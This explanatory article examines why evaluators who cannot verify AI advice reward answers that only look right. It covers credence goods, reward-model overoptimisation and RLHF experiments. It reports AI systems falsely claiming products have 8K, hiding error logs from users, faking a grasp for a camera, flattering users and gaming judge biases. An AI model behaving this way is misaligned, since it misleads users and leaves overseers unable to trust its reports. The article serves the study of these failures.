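# Incentive distortions when evaluators cannot verify AI advice

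## What does it mean that an evaluator cannot check AI advice?

People ask AI systems for medical, legal, financial and technical advice, and other people and programs score the answers. Developers train models on these scores, and buyers use them to choose between models. An evaluator here is any person or program whose score determines whether an AI output earns a reward, a high rank or a user's acceptance. Incentive distortions arise when the evaluator often cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. Part of the reward then goes to answers that only look right, and training on such rewards can make a model's answers more convincing faster than it makes them more correct.

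In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated a shop where a customer who wants a television with 8K resolution asks a chatbot which of three sets to buy. Only the chatbot could see the table of specifications. The chatbot was Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, and a larger language model played the customer. After training on the customer's immediate ratings, the chatbot said that two of the sets had 8K resolution, when none of them did. The customer rated the conversation before any television arrived, when the false answer was more welcome than the true one.

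### Why checking fails

Someone who buys a television on an AI's advice will find out afterward whether the advice was good. In other cases the evaluator may never find out, for reasons that vary.

Evaluators often cannot check AI advice because they lack expertise. In *But it sounded confident*, 115 people read medical advice from a chatbot and said whether they thought it accurate. For two accurate answers about chest pain, 79 and 87 per cent agreed. For an inaccurate answer about chest pain, 27 per cent agreed, 31 per cent were neutral and 42 per cent disagreed. Many lay readers evidently recognised the bad advice, but well over half did not object to it. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses (2024)* reports a worse result, with participants rating AI answers of low accuracy about as valid and trustworthy as answers from doctors. Lay readers probably know no more about medicine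 now than they did then, although the models have changed.

Even an expert may lack the time to check advice. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) remarked that he could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of his beliefs, but not for all of them. Evaluators of AI output work under tighter time limits. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of some 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is more than most people can read in that time.

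Some information never reaches the evaluator. A chatbot that searches the web processes pages that its user does not open, and the user then gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down based on the answer alone. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this situation in *When Your AIs Deceive You* with a simple example. An AI assistant tries to install graphics drivers and fails. In one run the log shows the error message, and in another the assistant has suppressed it. A person who compares the two logs may well prefer the one without the error. Even an excellent system administrator could make this choice, because they see only the logs and not the machine itself.

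Outcomes can also come too late to affect the score. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* mentions a ChatGPT user who went to hospital with bromism, a form of poisoning, after following advice on how to eat less salt. A rating given on the day of the conversation could not have reflected the hospital stay. Some outcomes never show whether the advice helped. A patient who takes a precautionary drug and stays well does not learn whether she would have stayed well without it.

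The hardest cases are questions on which experts themselves disagree. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, a theoretical paper, offers a way to take them apart. It defines a "reliability ceiling" R\*, the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the input can remove, and splits the shortfall in two:

1 − R\* = δ_r + δ_u

Here δ_r stands for missing context that somebody could in principle supply, such as further tests in a medical diagnosis, and δ_u stands for matters with no fixed answer, such as taste in creative writing. The mathematics concerns what a model can achieve, not what an evaluator can detect, but the distinction seems just as useful for evaluators. Two cardiologists who disagree because only one has seen the scan may agree once both have seen it, but no document will settle a disagreement between two career advisers over how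 much salary a secure job is worth.

*True quality* is how good an expert with unlimited time and full information would find an output to be. A score can be mistaken only where such an expert would reach a verdict. Majumdar puts open-ended advice among the tasks with no fixed answer, but this is too coarse for most actual advice. Whether to take a job may be a matter of values, but advice about it can also include factual claims, such as what the job pays.

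### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the British government's AI Security Institute, follows the researcher Jan Leike in placing tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree, as they do about what a research paper implies. This distinction differs from the one between precise and vague questions.

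A fuzzy task can still be easy to judge. Nobody can write down a complete rule for what counts as a bus in a photograph, yet almost anyone can grade the answer "there is a bus in this picture". Bowkis and colleagues therefore use a separate term, "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", for fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Random errors tend to cancel once enough evaluators vote, but if the evaluators share a bias, more votes only make the wrong verdict look more secure.

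Crisp tasks can also be hard to check, at least in practice. A long proof is either valid or not, but finding the flaw may take a specialist days, and Bowkis and colleagues list compelling but false proofs among the errors that current models make. A *hard-to-check task* is any task, crisp or fuzzy, on which the evaluator's judgement of an output is slow, costly or systematically mistaken. Whether a task is hard to check also depends on the evaluator. The same computer program is easy to check with a full set of tests but hard to check in ten minutes without them.

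Later experience corrects some mistaken judgements. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues note that this kind of correction works well in fields where hypotheses are easy to test, such as physics, and less well in fields such as psychology. Even in physics, correction can come too late to help an evaluator, as it did for anyone who had to grade a paper on the aether in 1880.

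### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists have studied the same difficulty in ordinary markets since the 1970s. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished the qualities of a product that a buyer can learn about before buying from those the buyer cannot. Nelson (1974), *Advertising as Information*, calls the style of a dress a "search quality", because the customer can inspect it in the shop, and the taste of canned tuna an "experience quality", because the customer must buy the can first. Both kinds of quality give the buyer some power over the seller, since a false claim about a dress mostly fails in the shop and a false claim about tuna may lose the seller the next sale.

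*Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the *credence good*, a good or service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it. Car repair is the usual example. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) explains that the customer can typically tell afterwards whether the repair was sufficient but not whether it was necessary. If a mechanic replaces the whole engine when the car needed only a small adjustment, the car still runs, and the customer may even come back satisfied.

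Buyers' expertise seems to make a difference in such markets. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006), the standard survey of the field, cites a Swiss study of seven major operations, in which the average person was one third more likely to have one than a physician or a member of a physician's family. This evidence is only suggestive, because physicians may have different attitudes to surgery as well as better information about whether they need it.

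Much advice is almost by nature a credence good, because people ask for advice when they do not know what they need. Hu and Lei (2023) observe in *Credibility in Credence Goods Markets* that sellers of credence goods often act as experts who advise customers on what is suitable. Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that a customer who could make the diagnosis alone might have no credence-goods problem.

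A product can have several kinds of what Nelson called "qualities", and so can a piece of advice. An evaluator can inspect its clarity, tone and length immediately. A customer learns whether a recommended television has 8K resolution after plugging it in. Whether a recommended operation was necessary may never be known. An evaluator who scores an answer on the spot can use only the qualities open to inspection and whatever he or she already knew.

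The comparison has limits. In the standard economic model the expert knows what the customer needs and may earn more by misstating it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer expressly set aside experts who differ in their ability to diagnose, or whose effort the customer cannot observe. A chatbot may well have the diagnosis wrong, and it collects no larger fee for a new engine. What stands in for the fee is the score. (Economists have begun to use the framework for AI all the same: *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty (2025)* reports simulated markets in which language models play both the experts and the customers.)

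### How scores train a model

A language model generates text by drawing one token after another from a set of probabilities, so it can answer the same question differently each time. In reinforcement learning, developers sample several answers to a question, and an evaluator or a program scores each one. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. This process repeats over many questions. The adjustment depends on the score, not the reason for it, so an answer becomes more likely whether it scored well for its correct facts or its confident manner.

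In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the scores come from people, who compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. Developers train the model to produce answers that people would probably choose.

Asking a person about every sampled answer would cost too much, so developers usually train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict people's choices. In the usual formula, if answers A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If A's reward is one point higher than B's, this probability is 73 per cent, and if it is two points higher, 88 per cent. The formula has no term for correctness, which affects the reward only insofar as it affected people's choices.

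An *AI judge* is a language model that grades another model's outputs, usually from written instructions. It is faster and cheaper than a person. Liang and colleagues used one instead of human customers to choose between pairs of shop conversations.

A *rubric* is a list of weighted criteria for grading an open-ended answer. A rubric for medical advice might give three points for naming a dangerous drug interaction and one for plain language. An AI judge can mark each item separately and add up the points to get the score, but someone still has to choose the criteria.

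### True quality, approval and training reward

Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities that people easily confuse. Their "oracle reward" is what developers actually want, such as a correct program, and is called true quality here. Their "human reward" is the verdict that an evaluator with limited time gives, called *approval* here. Their "proxy human reward" is the automatic stand-in for approval that the training algorithm increases, called *training reward* here.

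Evaluators' approval differs from an answer's true quality when checking fails. Evaluators under pressure take shortcuts and overlook subtle errors, and Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long. Training reward also differs from approval, because a reward model or other automatic score imitates evaluators imperfectly.

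The programming task in the same paper allows a rough comparison of the two gaps. A program counted as correct if it passed every test in a set that averaged 34 tests. Evaluators in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so Wen and colleagues based the training reward on the two simplest tests in the set. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between one evaluator and another. Actual correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with those verdicts. The reward therefore approximated the evaluators' fallible verdicts well, and a closer approximation would not have made the verdicts more accurate.

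*Reward hacking* means raising the training reward without raising true quality. Sometimes people notice and approval stays low. Wen and colleagues describe a summarising model that scored well on an automatic measure although its summaries were barely readable. Reward hacking is more worrying when approval also rises, because the people who might have rejected the output then accept it. Wen and colleagues call this "U-Sophistry" (the U is for "unintended") and found it in small models after ordinary RLHF.

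Satisfaction and true quality also diverged in the simulated television shop. Liang and colleagues scored true quality as 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the television did not meet the customer's requirement. For a suitable television, the score was the lowest price of any suitable television divided by the price paid. As training on immediate ratings went on, satisfaction rose but average true quality fell below zero, which means that customers would on average have done better to buy nothing.

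One measure of how often evaluators fail in this way is the *false positive rate*, the share of wrong outputs that an evaluator accepts as right. It can be high even when overall accuracy is high. If a model is right nine times in ten, an evaluator who approves everything is 90 per cent accurate but has a false positive rate of 100 per cent.

### What the verdict decides

The same verdict can be used to train a model, rank models and help a user decide whether to rely on an answer. Chatbot Arena, a public website, lets users enter a question, see answers from two models and vote for one. The votes rank commercial models, and Wen and colleagues also trained a reward model on them. Lang and colleagues point out that OpenAI's privacy policy, as of 2024, allowed the company to train on feedback from ordinary chats, such as a thumbs-up.

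Evaluators' mistakes have different effects in training and in ranking. In training, one mistaken vote among thousands does little, but a consistent preference for confident answers keeps pushing the model in that direction. In a ranking, errors distort the order when they favour one model's style, but not when they favour every model equally. *When AI Gives Advice (2025)* illustrates how much a ranking can depend on the measure. When participants rated advice on everyday well-being, the older GPT-4o beat GPT-5 on every metric except sycophancy, although GPT-5 scored higher on benchmarks. Neither ranking shows which model's advice would have helped people more once they followed it.

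Individuals who rely on AI advice are directly exposed to bad answers. *Credible, Not Always Correct (2026)* examined Reddit users who had used AI for legal advice. A minority compared several models or asked a community to review the advice. Most did not mention checking it before they acted, though some may have done so.

People can also approve of advice without relying on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants decide on a donation after talking to a chatbot, to another person or to nobody. Participants judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and also more sycophantic. Their donations did not vary with the source of the advice, or with whether they had received any. The result might differ for larger decisions, such as those about a diagnosis or a lawsuit, but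 it is a reason not to treat high ratings of advice as evidence that people act on it.

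## Why can rewarding advice that looks right produce advice that is wrong?

Suppose a company is choosing between two models that answer customers' questions. Its evaluators approve every right answer, but they also approve some wrong ones. Model A is right 70 per cent of the time, and evaluators approve 40 per cent of its wrong answers. Model B is right only 65 per cent of the time, but its wrong answers are more convincing, and evaluators approve 70 per cent of them. Out of 100 answers from each model, evaluators approve on average 82 from A (70 right and 12 wrong) and 89.5 from B (65 right and 24.5 wrong). B gets more approvals, so the company picks it even though it is less accurate. Only 73 per cent of B's approved answers are right, compared with 85 per cent of A's.

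If q is the share of right answers and f is the false positive rate, the approval rate is

q + (1 − q)f

Raising accuracy (q) by one percentage point adds 1 − f points of approval, and raising the false positive rate (f) by one point adds 1 − q. For A these gains are 0.6 and 0.3, so a developer who wants more approval does better to make A more accurate. For B they are 0.3 and 0.35, so making B's wrong answers more convincing raises approval slightly more than making B more accurate. These numbers are invented, and the example leaves out that real evaluators also reject some right answers and real models can decline to answer.

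Reinforcement learning makes the same sort of choice many thousands of times, but between answers instead of models. If an evaluator rejects a wrong answer with an obvious slip and accepts one with a subtle slip, subtle slips become more common relative to obvious ones. *We Need a Science of Scheming* (2026), from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for covert misbehaviour, applies this argument to oversight in general. Overseers give a low score to the misbehaviour they detect, while undetected misbehaviour that helps with the task keeps its full reward. The argument shows the direction of this pressure but not its size. A check that catches most errors may well leave fewer errors in total, even if the remaining ones are harder to spot.

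### Effort on substance and on appearance

The choice between A and B treats both models as fixed. Economists have also studied how people change their work when only part of it affects their pay. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses proposals to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Teachers could also raise the scores without teaching anything. In 1989 a South Carolina school caught a teacher giving test answers to her geography classes to improve her performance rating.

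In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker puts effort into each task until a little more would cost as much as it earns. A simple case for advice has two kinds of effort, s for substance and a for appearance. The evaluator sees appearance fully but sees only a fraction v of the substance. The adviser's reward is v·s + a, and the cost of the effort is (s² + a²)/2, so the adviser maximises

v·s + a − (s² + a²)/2

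The adviser adds substance until the effort needed for one more unit, s, equals the reward for that unit, v. The same rule applies to appearance, where the effort is a and the reward is 1, so the adviser chooses s = v and a = 1.

With an expert evaluator (v = 0.9), the adviser puts in 0.9 units of substance and 1 unit of appearance. If v is only 0.1, the advice is just as polished, but substance drops to 0.1. The score understates this loss because it falls by only 44 per cent, from 1.81 to 1.01, while substance falls by 89 per cent.

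The model assumes that the adviser cares only about the score, that the evaluator never discounts polish, and that work on appearance does not make work on substance harder. The last assumption favors substance. Holmstrom and Milgrom mostly study workers who divide the same limited attention between tasks. If the cost of effort is (s + a)²/2, the adviser works only on whichever task raises the score more, and work on substance falls to zero for any v below 1, even 0.9.

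Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that an employer may do best to pay a fixed wage when a contract cannot measure some of the work. For example, a bonus for finishing on time would draw a home-remodelling contractor's attention away from courtesy and careful work, and most contractors will do some careful work without a bonus. This remedy does not carry over to training, because the algorithm has nothing to reinforce if every answer earns the same score. A language model also doesn't tire, so the equivalent of a worker's effort has to be something like the amount of training needed to change the model's outputs. A confident tone probably takes little training and a correct diagnosis much more, but this will vary by task.

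### Quality, bias and noise

In both examples the score rewards something other than quality. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write an AI judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias here means the judge's preference for features that don't improve an answer, such as length or self-praise. Noise is random error. Reward hacking occurs when average bias rises while average true quality stays level or falls.

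Suppose a careful answer has a true quality of 7, while a padded one has a true quality of 6 but gains 2 points because the judge likes length. Noise moves each score up or down by as much as 3 points, so the careful answer may well win a single comparison. Over thousands of comparisons the noise averages out, and careful answers score 7 on average while padded ones score 8. Training then makes padding more common, because the model can learn to write longer answers but has no way to influence the noise.

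Bias probably also accumulates because the same trick works on many questions. A sentence praising the answer's own thoroughness fits an answer about tax as well as one about chest pain, even though the correct answers need different facts. Wang and colleagues deliberately added known biases to a judge, and training led the model to exploit them in six of eight settings.

### Overoptimising a reward model

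In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far developers can push an imperfect score before quality suffers. This decline is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The GPT-3 family models they used are now dated, but later researchers still build on the result.

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human labellers, who would have cost too much. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then raised the proxy's score using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and a program keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. With both methods, the gold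 score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score kept rising.

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far a model's probabilities have moved from where they started. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for a thousand answers and 10 for sixty thousand. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold score was close to

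d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

α reflects how fast the gold score improves at first, and β how strongly further optimisation erodes the gain. In the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is gone by d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data on up to a thousand answers, and it still held when they tested it on up to sixty thousand. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and training on more comparisons also reduced the erosion, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing.

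It may seem odd that the gold score fell instead of levelling off. Random error in the proxy would not explain it. Suppose that the proxy's score equals the gold score plus an independent error, and that both follow bell curves. An answer that the proxy scores x points above average will then on average have a gold score above average by

x · Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(error))

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. Error of this kind dilutes the gain but never reverses it.

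Gao and colleagues think the fall came mainly from answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may be better within the ordinary range of lengths, and a proxy that learns this will keep rewarding extra length well past the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues had seen models produce very long answers when short ones would have been better.

The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. Some newer methods train a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgments are used in place of the gold score.

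More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the possible gain depends on the number of comparisons. In their theory, it grows roughly in proportion to

√(min{log M, K})

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that developers allow. The square root comes from a fact about bell curves: the best of n random draws lies further above the average as n grows, but only about as fast as √(log n). And M comparisons can give information about at most 2M answers, so allowing more divergence does not help once the comparisons have nothing more to tell.

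Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted effect of M, the number of comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, smaller proxies and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a fit to the square root of log M explained 99 per cent of the variation in the best gain, while a linear fit to M explained only 57 per cent. Log M fitted almost as well as its square root. If the square-root rule holds, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the best achievable gain by only about 40 per cent.

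In both studies another model replaced the human evaluator, so they measure the gap between training reward and approval but not the gap between approval and true quality. Gao and colleagues call this omission the main limitation of their work. More comparisons would narrow only the first gap.

### What the evaluator cannot see

Gao and colleagues cite a robot hand from 2017 as an example of what their experiment missed. People watched video of a simulated hand and said which attempts at grasping a ball looked better. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* recounts that the robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be holding it. This looked like a successful grasp because a flat image gives few clues to depth. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

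DeepMind (2017) described a different failure in the same line of work. When people stopped giving feedback early in training, the reward predictor's estimates were too high for situations that nobody had rated. In one game, the agent learned to keep hitting the ball back and forth rather than win or lose a point. People could have seen the problem if they had kept watching, so more feedback would probably have helped. It would not have helped with the robot hand, because people were watching and approved of what they saw.

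Lang and colleagues explain failures like the robot hand's in general terms. They assume that a person who sees only part of what happened forms a belief about the rest, estimates how good the outcome was and tends to prefer the run with the higher estimate. Ordinary RLHF then favours the behaviour with the highest average estimate, which may not have the highest average true value. They define two ways the result can go wrong, each compared with the truly best behaviour.

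*Deceptive inflation* occurs when an assistant's behaviour makes people overestimate the results by more on average, and so looks better to them. The assistant that suppresses the error message from a failed installation is an example. Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 to the user, a failure with a hidden error −6, because the user must find the fault later, and an untouched system 0. A user who sees the error gives the run −5. A user who sees an empty log, and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a hidden failure and a 90 per cent chance that the assistant tried nothing, gives it −0.6, so the worse outcome gets the better score. The hidden failure would score lower only if the user put its chance above 83 per cent. Lang and colleagues calculated a similar threshold for their own version of the example, and in simulations the assistant's behaviour changed where they had predicted.

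*Overjustification* occurs when training leads people to underestimate an assistant's results by less on average, but lowers the true value of those results. Suppose an assistant installs a software package, and by default the log stays empty if all goes well. A quiet success is worth 10 to the user, and a success with a long, tedious log is worth 8. If the user thinks an empty log is equally likely to mean that the assistant skipped the job, which is worth 0, they rate a quiet success at 5. They rate the success with the long log at 8, so training favours it, and the user loses 2 points of value for reassurance. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting going over last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

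Their main theorem states that, if training for approval and training for true value lead to really different behaviour, at least one of these two faults must occur. The reasoning is short. Write J for the average true value of a behaviour and J_obs for the average value that people estimate. The difference between them is

J_obs − J = average overestimate − average underestimate

If the behaviour that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best behaviour does not look best, then the one that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the other. Its J_obs − J is therefore larger, so people either overestimate it by more or underestimate it by less. Overestimating it by more, together with the higher J_obs, is deceptive inflation. Underestimating it by less, together with the lower J, is overjustification.

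The theorem concerns the end point of training with unlimited comparisons, and it assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. It does not show that the two behaviours differ in any given case, or by how much. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people do not calculate expected values over everything that might have happened, but expect actual evaluators to do at least as badly.

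There would be no gap if the evaluator knew exactly how the assistant behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, even if she saw nothing. She could work out how often installations fail and how often the assistant hides a failure, and allow for both. Nobody can do this for a real language model, but it suggests that evaluators who know how a model tends to behave should be harder to mislead.

A developer might try to correct for the missing information by modelling what evaluators believe. When Lang and colleagues tried this in four small test cases, training found the truly best behaviour in three of them. But this method cannot always work. For example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant switched off error messages, so the developer cannot learn how much the user minds losing those messages from any number of comparisons between logs.

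### Deception without intent

Deceptive inflation does not require a model that intends to deceive. Following earlier work, Lang and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. A training algorithm can produce such behaviour by keeping whatever scored well. The robot hand tried many movements, and people preferred the ones that looked like a grasp. This training did not require the robot to know that there was a camera or that anyone was watching.

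The reward model experiments also suggest that the distortion can arise without deliberate gaming. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, yet the gold score still fell. They warned that their formulas might not hold for models that could. According to Apollo Research, some current models do reason about what will earn a reward, and training will reinforce this reasoning where it raises the score. Deliberate gaming would then add to the distortion.

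### When the distortion stays small

If evaluators' mistakes are unrelated to style, the better model still gets more approval. If evaluators had accepted 40 per cent of wrong answers from both A and B, B's approval would have been 79 per cent, and the company would have chosen A. Aouad and colleagues obtained a similar result in training. When they added random errors that reversed about a third of the gold model's labels, the best gain still grew with the number of comparisons in much the same way.

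Optimising less also limits the damage. Choosing the best of four answers by an imperfect score is unlikely to find one that exploits the score's worst flaw, but long training may well do so. It is hard to know when to stop, because the training reward keeps rising after true quality has peaked, and only a separate, more reliable measure can show the peak. Developers often add a penalty for moving far from the original model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this worked like stopping earlier and did not improve the trade-off between quality and distance from the original model, though they cautioned that the result might depend on their settings.

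The distortion is also small where substance takes less effort to produce than its imitation. If appearance takes ten times as much effort in the model, so that the total effort is (s² + 10a²)/2, the adviser puts in only 0.1 units of it. Substance remains at v, so an evaluator who sees little still gets little substance, but now with little polish. Wang and colleagues found a hint of this in training. One of their injected biases favoured a strict output format that the small model had trouble producing even on request, and the model adopted that format more slowly than the other tricks. In the two settings where no hacking appeared, they suspect that the favoured feature was too rare in the model's answers to be discovered during training.

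Substance can also make it easier to look good. A lawyer who understands a statute will usually explain it more clearly than one who doesn't. In the effort model, this means subtracting a term such as 0.5·s·a from the original cost. Even an evaluator with v = 0.1 then gets 0.8 units of substance instead of 0.1, because substance now helps the adviser look good.

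## Does training on human approval make wrong answers more convincing?

Several experiments show that people who cannot check an answer reward features that have little to do with whether it is right. It is harder to show that training on their approval then makes wrong answers more convincing, because people must judge the same model from before and after the training. Wen and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2024. Other papers often cite it as a natural example of the effect, but critics have since found serious faults in its training setup.

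### What people reward when they cannot check

An assertive tone makes errors harder to notice. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had models answer at different levels of assertiveness and asked crowdworkers to mark errors. They were less likely to spot false statements in the more assertive answers. The paper also offers preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive.

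Confidence is a reasonable sign that a person is right, because a colleague who is often confidently wrong loses credibility. A language model can write in the same tone whether or not it has the facts, so its confidence is probably a less reliable sign.

People also favour answers that agree with them. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by endorsing a mistaken belief the user has just stated. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views, and some even preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. However, Wen and colleagues point out that in the part of the study with human judges, the misleading answers came from a model explicitly instructed to deceive. That part of the study therefore shows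 that people can fall for such answers, but not that ordinary training produces them.

Length has a similar effect. Kabir and colleagues (2023) compared ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with those on Stack Overflow. ChatGPT's answers were often both long-winded and wrong, but participants still preferred a good number of them. Some evidence also comes from a training experiment, described by Wen and colleagues, in which Singhal and colleagues (2023) trained a model on a reward learned from users' upvotes on the Stack Exchange sites. The model's answers became longer and worse.

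A chatty manner may also make wrong answers more convincing. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports on a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. People commonly assume that machines lack human intuition and judgement, but the more conversational the chatbot was, the less its users held this against it, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Verification tools made users more sceptical.

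### People stop saying "I don't know"

An evaluator who cannot check an answer could say so. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still admit ignorance when an AI answer is available. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer, and some could also consult Step 3.5 Flash, a language model from StepFun.

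The researchers chose the questions because this model almost always got them wrong. If its advice were reliable, a fall in "I don't know" answers would mean little, since it is sensible to follow good advice. Three stronger models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, were often right on five of the six questions, but all failed on the hardest one, about the vehicle a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*.

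In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the time, while those who could consult it did so only 6 per cent of the time. The live model had failed to respond to about a tenth of the requests, so the second experiment used stored wrong answers. The gap was wider there, with participants declining 44 per cent of the time without AI and 3 per cent with it. The other three experiments showed the same pattern.

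Accuracy also fell. With no money at stake, participants answered correctly 27.5 per cent of the time without AI and 9.2 per cent with it. The AI group answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up correct answers they would otherwise have reached. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average rose from 30 to 76 on a scale from 0 to 100.

Three of the experiments also tested a small incentive. Some participants earned ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Under this rule, they could expect to gain from answering only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. When reminded of the rule before every question, participants consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and their accuracy rose from 11 to 16 per cent. Their share of "I don't know" answers rose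 from 2 to 8 per cent, compared with 41 per cent among participants who had the same incentive but no AI.

In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically. With money at stake, participants who saw it gave 14 per cent right answers and declined to answer 7 per cent of the time. If both figures are shares of all six questions, as the definitions suggest, the remaining 79 per cent were wrong. That works out to an average net loss of about 39 cents over the six questions, compared with about 4 cents for participants without AI.

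Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that the incentive would do less to encourage "I don't know" answers when AI was available. None of the three experiments supported this prediction. The incentive's effect seems not to have depended on the AI, but it was too weak to undo much of the AI's effect, though larger rewards might do more.

It is also unclear how far the result extends to advice that is usually right, since the AI here was almost always wrong. All six questions concerned one narrow subject, and the researchers did not record whether participants looked anything up elsewhere. Participants were answering questions rather than grading a model, but a rater reading a fluent answer is in much the same position. If raters seldom report that they cannot tell whether an answer is right, developers will probably record approval where they should have recorded no verdict.

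### The same model before and after training

Wen and colleagues used two tasks with known right answers. In the reading task, the model received a question about a long passage, along with two possible answers, and had to choose one and write an argument for it. In the programming task, it had to write a program to solve a stated problem. Wen and colleagues used Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming, both of which had 7 billion parameters and were small even for 2024. They first trained the models to imitate good answers, then applied reinforcement learning.

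They tried two training rewards for the reading task. One came from a reward model that imitated people who had judged such arguments without a time limit in an earlier study. The other came from a general reward model they trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they lacked enough human verdicts to train a reward model, so they used the two simplest tests instead.

The researchers then hired people to judge the model's answers from before and after the reinforcement learning, using 250 questions from each task. The reading evaluators were 35 native English speakers from the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and they had three minutes for each question. The programming evaluators were ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, who had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. No evaluator knew which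 version of the model had produced an answer, and none saw the same question twice.

The evaluators stated how confident they were that the answer was right, in steps of 25 per cent, and anything above 50 per cent counted as approval. The results were similar under all three rewards:

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
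| Reading, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise does not come from a change in which questions it failed. In the first reading setup, evaluators were wrong 58.5 per cent of the time on a choice between two answers, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

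The evidence suggests that carelessness did not cause the rise in errors. Evaluators on the reading task used their full three minutes with both versions of the model. Those on the programming task spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for 71 to 90 per cent of the evaluators, depending on the setup, so the higher averages were not due to a few gullible people.

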